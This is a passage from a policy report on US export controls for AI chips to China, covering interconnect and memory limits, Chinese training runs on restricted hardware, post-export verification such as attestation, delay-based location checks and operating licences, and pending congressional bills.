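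DeepSeek has worked out how fast the links must be for one kind of traffic. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sending a token to an expert and back takes 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token. The expert performs 6hd operations on it, where d, the width of the expert's inner layer, is 3,072. The chip can hide the communication behind the arithmetic as long as

C ÷ B ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

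where C is its computing speed and B its interconnect bandwidth. Each GB/s of interconnect is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H20 at its 16-bit peak needs about 24 GB/s and has 900. An RTX 4090 needs about 54 GB/s, close to the 64 GB/s that its PCIe connection carries in both directions together. DeepSeek advises chip designers to aim for this balance instead of adding bandwidth without limit.

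The formula covers only traffic to and from experts, the smallest of the three kinds in the Shenzhen measurements, so a gaming card would still handle the other two poorly. But the formula suggests that a limit on link speed has to be much lower than the 600 GB/s in the October 2022 rule to slow a well-designed training program.

Limiting on-chip memory would slow sparse attention and very short operations more than the matrix multiplication that does most of the arithmetic in training. Matrix multiplication kept the Ascend's matrix units 85% to 95% busy. Sparse attention, a newer technique in which the model looks up only selected earlier tokens, took about a quarter of the computing time, and its main program spent most of that time moving data. Data movement also slowed thousands of very short operations, so the Shenzhen team combined some of them to keep intermediate results on the die.

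### Training runs on restricted chips

The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s in less than two months. Nvidia had been able to sell the H800 in China for nearly seven months before the US government stopped the sales. The chip's main limitation was its slower links, so the run is good evidence that a 400 GB/s limit on link speed was too loose, but it is little evidence about limits on computing speed or memory.

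Tencent's use of the H20 is a harder test, because the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP. Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, has 389 billion parameters, and Tencent's project notes list the H20 as the training chip. Gupta, Walker and Reddie found that the published training script uses eight GPUs per server and exchanges data directly over a fast data-centre network. The script also spreads the weights, gradients and optimizer's averages over many machines. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which understates how much slower the H20 computes.

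IFP pointed out that the instructions published with the code cover only fine-tuning, a smaller stage after the main training run. That makes it likely, but not certain, that Tencent used H20s for the whole run. The model would fit on 65 H20s by the 16-byte rule. IFP estimated that a cluster below the supercomputer limit of about 2,700 chips would have needed four to nine months to train it, and suspected that Tencent's cluster was larger. Tencent would have needed the extra time or chips because of the H20's low computing speed, not a lack of memory.

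The 2026 evidence comes mostly from Huawei's chips, which US rules don't stop Chinese companies from buying at home, but it still shows what developers can do with less memory per processor. The Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a finished model and takes much less computing than the main run. A Shenzhen institute reports that its post-trained version averaged 77.33% on planning and scheduling problems, up from 70.16% for the original model.

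| Run | Chips | Main handicap | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800s | NVLink at 400 GB/s instead of 900 | Full training in under two months |
| Hunyuan-Large, 2024 | H20s, number unknown | 15% of the H100's TPP | At least fine-tuning, probably full training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | 64 GB per processor | Post-training only |
| DeepSeek V5, planned | Ascend 950s | Not yet known | Full training, reportedly in 2027 |

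Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers had done well at inference but were struggling with training. But DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls the plan a crucial test for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

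Huawei's plans for the Ascend 950 also cast doubt on using memory to separate training chips from chips for running models. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT has faster memory, 144 GB at 4 TB/s, and is for both decode and training, according to the Russian article *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026).

### Running models as part of building them

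Training now involves running models as well as adjusting their weights. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Models generate both the answers and the synthetic data during decode, the phase in which the H20 keeps up with the H100. IFP cites analysts who expected inference to use 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026.

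Suppose a developer has a 70-billion-parameter model generate a trillion tokens and then trains it on them. For generation, the table uses the ideal decode rates calculated earlier for eight-chip servers. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, or about 420 billion operations per token. For training, the table again uses an assumed 40% of peak speed.

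| Server of eight chips | Days to write a trillion tokens | Days to learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 685 | 10,300 |
| H100 | 636 | 1,540 |

The H20 server generates tokens almost as fast as the H100 server but takes nearly seven times as long to train on them. A developer with both kinds of chip could generate tokens on the H20s, which would free about 29% of the H100s' time. The real saving could be larger, because the table assumes full batches. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that reinforcement learning often leaves small batches at the end, when only a few answers are still running. A faster way of passing data between experts sped up such work by up to 1.96 times, compared with 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference.

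Generating training data is inference, the work Nvidia designed the H20 for. No property or test of the chip can distinguish generating text for a customer from generating text to train the next model. A limit on memory bandwidth would slow both, which is partly why IFP asked BIS for one. As an alternative, IFP proposed controlling every data-centre chip whose packaged HBM would need a licence if sold separately.

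### Limiting which chips can connect

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a different kind of limit in 2024. A "fixed set" leaves each chip's speed and memory alone but restricts which other chips it can exchange data with at high speed. The aim is to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer", as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) quotes them. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe how it could work:

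1. The manufacturer assembles a group of chips, called a pod, and authorises each chip to connect only to the others in it.
2. A protected circuit in the hardware checks the connections and the firmware.
3. Data can leave the pod only over a much slower link.
4. If the chips detect changed firmware or an extra chip, they stop working.

In a proposed adjustable version, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it connects to. It can connect to only a set number of other chips, and only a regulator or another trusted body can raise that limit.

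The speed of the slow link decides whether the idea works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a physical switch that allows either about 1 megabit per second or the usual 400 gigabits per second. The table compares link speeds for the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming 140 GB of 16-bit gradients, 70 GB of 8-bit weights, and 32 bits per token of text.

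| Link out of the pod | Time to send one set of gradients | Time to load the model | Text tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 2.8 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 12.5 billion |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 31 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 6.5 days | 31,000 |

The text a model generates takes up far less data than the gradients exchanged in training. A server of eight H20s generates at most about 16,900 tokens per second, so even the slowest link could carry all its answers. The same link would be far too slow for ordinary training across pods. Loading a new model over it would take almost a week, so for each change an inspector would have to open the fast link or the operator would have to bring the model in on disks. Images and video would need more bandwidth than text.

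Pods must also be large enough to be useful for inference. DeepSeek's decode system spans 144 H800s with 11,520 GB of memory in total, more than the 10,700 GB it takes to train DeepSeek-V3. A pod of that size could train the model, but at 40% of peak speed a run of 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations would take almost two years. With 144 B200s, it would take about ten months. Regulators would therefore have to shrink the permitted pod as chips get faster, even though companies running large mixture-of-experts models would want larger pods.

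Limiting gaming cards to pods of one would make no difference to players, who need only one card, but would make it much harder to build a cluster from the cards. Ning and Wentzlaff's proposal for gaming designs that are poor at AI would instead slow each card. Either change would need new designs or firmware and wouldn't affect cards already sold.

Enforcement is the weak point because, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, no single component can detect every connection in the cluster. A server can detect only its own connections, and a network switch only the devices attached to it. Encrypting all traffic between chips would help, because a regulator could then control who receives the keys. The H100 can already encrypt its PCIe traffic, but NVLink would probably need similar circuits. A strictly fixed set of chips would also prevent operators from replacing broken ones. Tampering with only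 a few devices could let them carry data between many pods.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites recent reviews finding that most enforcement mechanisms of this kind were still policy proposals, not designs engineers could build. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests giving manufacturers a reason to build them by extending export controls to more chips but exempting those with certified security features, which could include sale in fixed sets.

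### Buying time or futile?

Researchers who call hardware limits futile point first to software. Gupta, Walker and Reddie write that Chinese developers have made up for weaker chips by using mixture-of-experts models, using numbers with fewer bits and spreading a model over many machines. They add that, because of export rules, Chinese buyers got a chip with more memory than the standard H100, which helps in training models that don't fit on one GPU.

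The corresponding objection to fixed sets is decentralised training, in which each group of chips trains alone for many steps before sharing its changes with the others, so the groups communicate much less. If each pod worked alone for 500 steps of ten seconds, it would have a full set of changes to the 70-billion-parameter model to send about every 83 minutes. A link of 1 gigabit per second would send them in 19 minutes, so the pods could train together, but a link of 1 megabit per second would take 13 days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will bring modest benefits in the near term and lose effect quickly as these methods improve. O'Gara and colleagues agree that decentralised training seriously threatens cluster limits, but think it would weaken on-chip licences and location checks less.

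Supporters of controls reply that a weaker chip still puts its owner at a disadvantage. By the estimate above, finishing a run the size of Hunyuan-Large's in 60 days takes 11,400 H20s instead of 1,700 H100s. Software that helps both chips doesn't remove that gap. DeepSeek tested its faster expert traffic on Nvidia and Huawei chips, and a company with H100s can use it too. Only methods that make up for a particular weakness, such as moving optimizer data out of a small memory, narrow the gap between chips. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem is the bans on advanced chips, not money. Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026) that DeepSeek still couldn't buy the computing power it needed.

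Halving the memory and speed of each chip does little if a buyer can have twice as many. IFP supports strict controls, but its cost estimates are one of the best arguments against relying on per-chip limits. The B30A is a proposed chip with half the B300's performance at half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the extra cost of an H200 cluster at about 50%, which the Chinese government could partly subsidise.

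On this view, a limit gains time only if it also restricts the total computing power a country can obtain. IFP estimated that US companies would get 31 times as much new AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2026 if the United States sold China no AI chips and nobody smuggled any. Smuggling 4% of US output would cut the ratio to between 11 and 12, and B30A sales would cut it to less than 4.

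How long the advantage would last depends partly on Huawei. IFP expected Huawei's 2026 output to be only 1% to 2% of US production. Shan and Patel think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

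## What can be verified after a chip has been exported?

A pre-export test or a foundry's layout file can establish what a chip is. After the sale, a government also needs to know where the chip is, who uses it and how many other chips it works with. Permanent physical properties help classify a chip, but they can't show that someone has moved it because they don't change with location. An H100, for example, has an 814-square-millimetre die and 50 MB of L2 cache whether it is in Singapore or Shenzhen.

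### What would prove a total of 12 million TPP?

The November 2026 limit applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The chips' TPP is easy to add up, and it takes at least 758 H100s to exceed the limit. The rest of the calculation depends on the data centre and its customers.

| What someone has to establish | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
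|---|---|---|
| How many chips of each type the site has | Sales records, inspections, signed reports from the chips | An operator can leave chips out |
| Which chips serve the companies concerned | Billing and scheduling records | The operator writes the records |
| Who owns each customer | Company registers, customer checks | Shell companies and intermediaries |
| Whether several sites work as one | Network plans, workload records | Operators can change this in software |

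A site with 5,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve such customers from their other computers, which would also make the total easier to check. Lawyers' summaries leave some doubt about whether the limit applies to all such customers together or to each one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the total access that "companies" receive, while National Law Review refers to access for "a company". Two customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit on the first reading but not on the second.

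TPP is also a rate, so it doesn't measure how long the chips are used. Read literally, the rule covers a data centre that rents out 758 H100s for an hour but not one that rents out 700 for a year.

BIS expects exporters to answer these questions with documents. According to National Law Review, exporters should obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. WilmerHale says that if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. According to its Federal Register text, the January 2026 rule on H200 sales similarly requires applicants to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

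Cloud providers already record much of the relevant data for billing, including chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as currently deployable. But each provider sees only its own customers. A company could rent from several unconnected data centres, each within the limit, and the rule would not add them together.

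There is little evidence from outside the data centre at this scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always show which building it is in. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A data centre at the limit of 758 H100s would need less than 0.8 megawatts, and it could grow to about 13 times the limit before satellites would reliably find it.

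Electricity meters work better for small sites. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An official with both figures could at least see when a data centre's power use doesn't match its GPU imports.

### Device identity and attestation

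A chip can carry a secret number, its private key, that the manufacturer sets in the factory and never reveals. The manufacturer publishes the matching public key in a signed certificate. Anyone can then check the chip's identity and state remotely, a process called attestation:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, usually by calculating a short digital fingerprint of each.
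3. It signs the measurements and the random number with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, which shows that a genuine chip produced the answer.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values that the manufacturer expects.

The random number stops an operator from replaying an old answer. The method relies on hardware that cannot be changed: the key, the circuits that sign with it, and the first piece of start-up code.

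Recent data-centre chips already support attestation. Nvidia describes it as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that runs a small program on each server. The program collects signed measurements, and an Nvidia verification service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. Fleet Intelligence can attest chips from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not from Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. This limit seems to come from the service rather than the chips, because Intel lists the H100 among the GPUs that its own verification service can attest. Nvidia also runs a public web service that supplies certificates for such checks, according to its documentation for network devices.

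Giving each chip its own key helps most in detecting diversion. A buyer that has resold 300 of its 1,000 chips cannot produce 1,000 different signatures from the remaining 700. Attestation could also help detect whether someone has switched on disabled compute units. An MI325X with all its units on would exceed the January 2026 ceiling, and a signed measurement could reveal the changed firmware, provided that it covers the settings that keep some of them off.

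Attestation is much less useful for checking the 12 million limit, because an operator benefits from showing too few chips. Signatures, like benchmarks, prove only a minimum. To find omitted chips, an inspector needs a list from another source, such as the manufacturer's sales records. Attestation also doesn't show who has rented a chip or what the program running on it is for.

### Location from signal delay

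No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a random number and receives the signed answer t milliseconds later, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip is at most

distance = 300 × t ÷ 2 = 150t kilometres

away. Hainan, in southern China, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 750 kilometres away and therefore can't be in China.

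Light travels about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables don't run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. These delays make a chip seem further away than it is. An operator can add delay but can't remove it, so only a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server. The verifier can repeat the test, keep the shortest time, and combine results from several servers.

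CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in 0.2 milliseconds. That accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres holds it.

The test needs the same fixed hardware as attestation. If someone extracted a chip's private key, another computer near the server could answer in its place, and the delay would prove only where that computer was. An answer without the GPU's signature is even weaker evidence of the chip's location.

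Nvidia has had a version of location checking since late 2025. It was optional for customers at first, which limited its use against smugglers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service at "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

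The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the tool to confirm identities and locations during BIS inspections but has not said what happens to a customer who does not comply.

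Even perfect location data would not reveal remote access, because a chip in Singapore that a Chinese company rents remotely is still at the location listed in its export papers.

### Operating licences that expire

A location check finds only the chips that answer it. A silent chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, in storage or cut off from the internet for security. An operating licence would settle the matter by making the chip stop working after a while unless somebody renewed its permission. It could work like this:

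1. The chip generates a random number, which the operator passes to the licence issuer.
2. The issuer checks its conditions, such as the chip's registered owner and location, and signs a licence containing that number and an allowance of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its permanent memory and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. The counter goes down as the chip computes. At zero, the chip blocks its own arithmetic circuits.

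The chip needn't be online between licence renewals. An allowance for 30 days at an H100's full 16-bit speed would be about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, and it would last longer if the chip did less work. An issuer could also cap a restricted customer's total by signing licences for no more than 757 H100s. It would still have to learn from someone else who the customer was, because the counter can't distinguish one user's operations from another's.

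No shipped AI chip is known to have such a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build the metering it would need:

- Thousands of small security blocks could be spread over the die, each guarding some essential circuits. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's total. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one sits exposed on the chip.
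- A separate guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- Designers could adapt counters that the H100 already has for operations, NVLink and PCIe traffic, memory accesses and power. This would cost least, but firmware can reach the counters, which Nvidia designed for debugging.

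The paper rates the third option weakest against a determined adversary and suggests it for cooperative domestic cloud providers. It favors the enclosed processor for chips that might end up with a hostile government.

### Checking a chip's report against its hardware

A signed report is reliable only if its signing key has not been stolen. Physical properties offer a second check because copying the key does not reproduce a chip's 80 GB of fast memory.

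A verifier could test a device's memory by sending a random number and asking the device to fill its memory with data calculated from that number, then return a digest computed by reading all the data in an unpredictable order. An H100 can read its 80 GB in about 24 milliseconds. A device that kept the data in a host computer and fetched it over PCIe, at about 64 GB/s in one direction, would need 1.25 seconds. The verifier could tell the two apart even with a generous allowance for network delay. An access-time test of the caches could similarly confirm that the responding chip has the on-chip memory of its declared model.

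Tests of a chip's caches can identify its design but not the individual chip. All H100s have the same caches, and the H200 has them too. An operator who had sold one H100 could therefore pass the test with another. Telling them apart requires a key unique to each chip or a similarly distinctive feature, such as the pattern of ones and zeros that SRAM cells settle into when powered on. Tiny manufacturing differences make that pattern different on each chip, and some security chips use it as a fingerprint. On-chip memory could help verification after export in this way, although its capacity would be irrelevant.

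Electricity use gives a rough check on how many chips an operator is running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 758 of them draw up to about 0.53 megawatts, not counting servers and cooling. If an operator declares 300 H100s and uses 2 megawatts, an inspector has a good reason to visit. But climate simulation also uses a lot of power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training this way.

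The same paper reports that programs trained on data from cooperative computing centres recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. If only 50 of 1,000 jobs were training runs, a program that classified both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time would flag about 48 training runs and 48 other jobs, so half its alarms would be false. Researchers haven't systematically tested these programs against operators who disguise their work.

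### Readiness and cost

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts mechanisms into four grades, from "currently deployable" down to "speculative". The table gives its ratings for the mechanisms relevant to counting computing power.

| Mechanism | Rating | What it adds to the count |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable | Chips and hours per customer, at one provider |
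| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | A rough ceiling on the number of chips |
| Recognising training from usage data | Currently deployable with cooperative operators | The kind of work |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Who the customer is |
| Metering on the chip | Requires research and development | Operations performed, wherever the chip is |

Only the method in the last row would still work if the operator were dishonest and the chip's location were unknown. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms started now, widespread metering would arrive between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne's 2025 estimate of one to four years for a new hardware feature covers only design, and chips without the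 feature would stay in use after that.

Another concern in the paper is that a rule about chip features is practical only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, and that may last only about as long as the delay.

### Easier exports for chips that report on themselves

The conditional export controls that rebuilding.tech proposes would exempt chips with certified security features, so a buyer in Malaysia could get a chip with verified location faster than one without it. Someone would have to certify that the features worked and withdraw the exemption when an attacker broke them. Withdrawing it would be hard for chips already sold.

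Some evidence suggests the incentive would work. Richard Rudometkin, vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new rules were delaying customers who had already passed checks.

BIS already eases export controls when certain conditions are met, but most of these conditions apply to buyers and governments. In July 2026 the Commerce Department allowed the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without licences. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) connects this to security cooperation and the country's promised investment in US data centres. A chip feature would be a more relevant condition than an investment, because it would stay with the chip even if the buyer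 broke its promises.

### Nvidia's objections and the replies

In August 2025, after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a general argument against built-in controls. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* describes the exchange. Nvidia argues that a control that can disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers" and would damage trust in American technology. Its main example is the 1993 Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

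A serious objection to operating licences is that if a single issuer could stop every chip, an attacker who stole its key or blocked its service could stop them too. Foreign customers would also have to trust the US government never to withhold renewals in an unrelated dispute. Spreading the licence checks over thousands of blocks on each chip removes the single point of failure inside the chip, but not the one at the issuer.

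The objection is much weaker against attestation and location checks, which need a signature but no ability to switch anything off. NVIDIA describes the Fleet Intelligence program as read-only and has published its source code, so customers can inspect what it sends. Customers also already rely on NVIDIA for signed firmware. A rule limited to data-centre chips would not cover some of NVIDIA's examples, such as game consoles and self-driving cars.

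In the August post, Nvidia defended software features on the grounds that they were optional. That defence doesn't cover a compulsory service for foreign neoclouds, and Chinese suspicion of the H20 suggests that some buyers will distrust any reporting. It is unknown how many would switch to other suppliers.

The feasibility of tracking is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for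 confirmation. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require location software is better evidence that at least basic tracking is feasible.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but needn't make it impossible. Someone must still inspect the hardware, which is difficult in a country that doesn't admit inspectors.

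### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Congress has not yet passed the Chip Security Act, but its chances improved greatly in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the act needed, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

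| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Due to go into the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block Blackwell-class chips for China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access | Due to go into the defence bill |
| Match Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment | Due to go into the defence bill |
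| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports | Passed by the Senate, then sent to the House |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over cloud access to chips | Not law |

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Companies' existing security practices could count toward compliance, and the commerce secretary could waive parts of the rules to protect US competitiveness.

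The March text of the Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted. Periodic audits or signals from the chip could satisfy this requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so an operator could prepare for each visit. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice.

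The March text also limits the department to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little since. If that wording remains, the Act could require Fleet Intelligence or something like it, but probably not operating licences that no chip yet supports.

The defence bill may also affect the 12 million limit. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover selling computing time. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for everything in the November rule. Nvidia has asked Congress to provide that authority, and the remote-access provisions of the AI Overwatch Act could do so for at least some of the rule.
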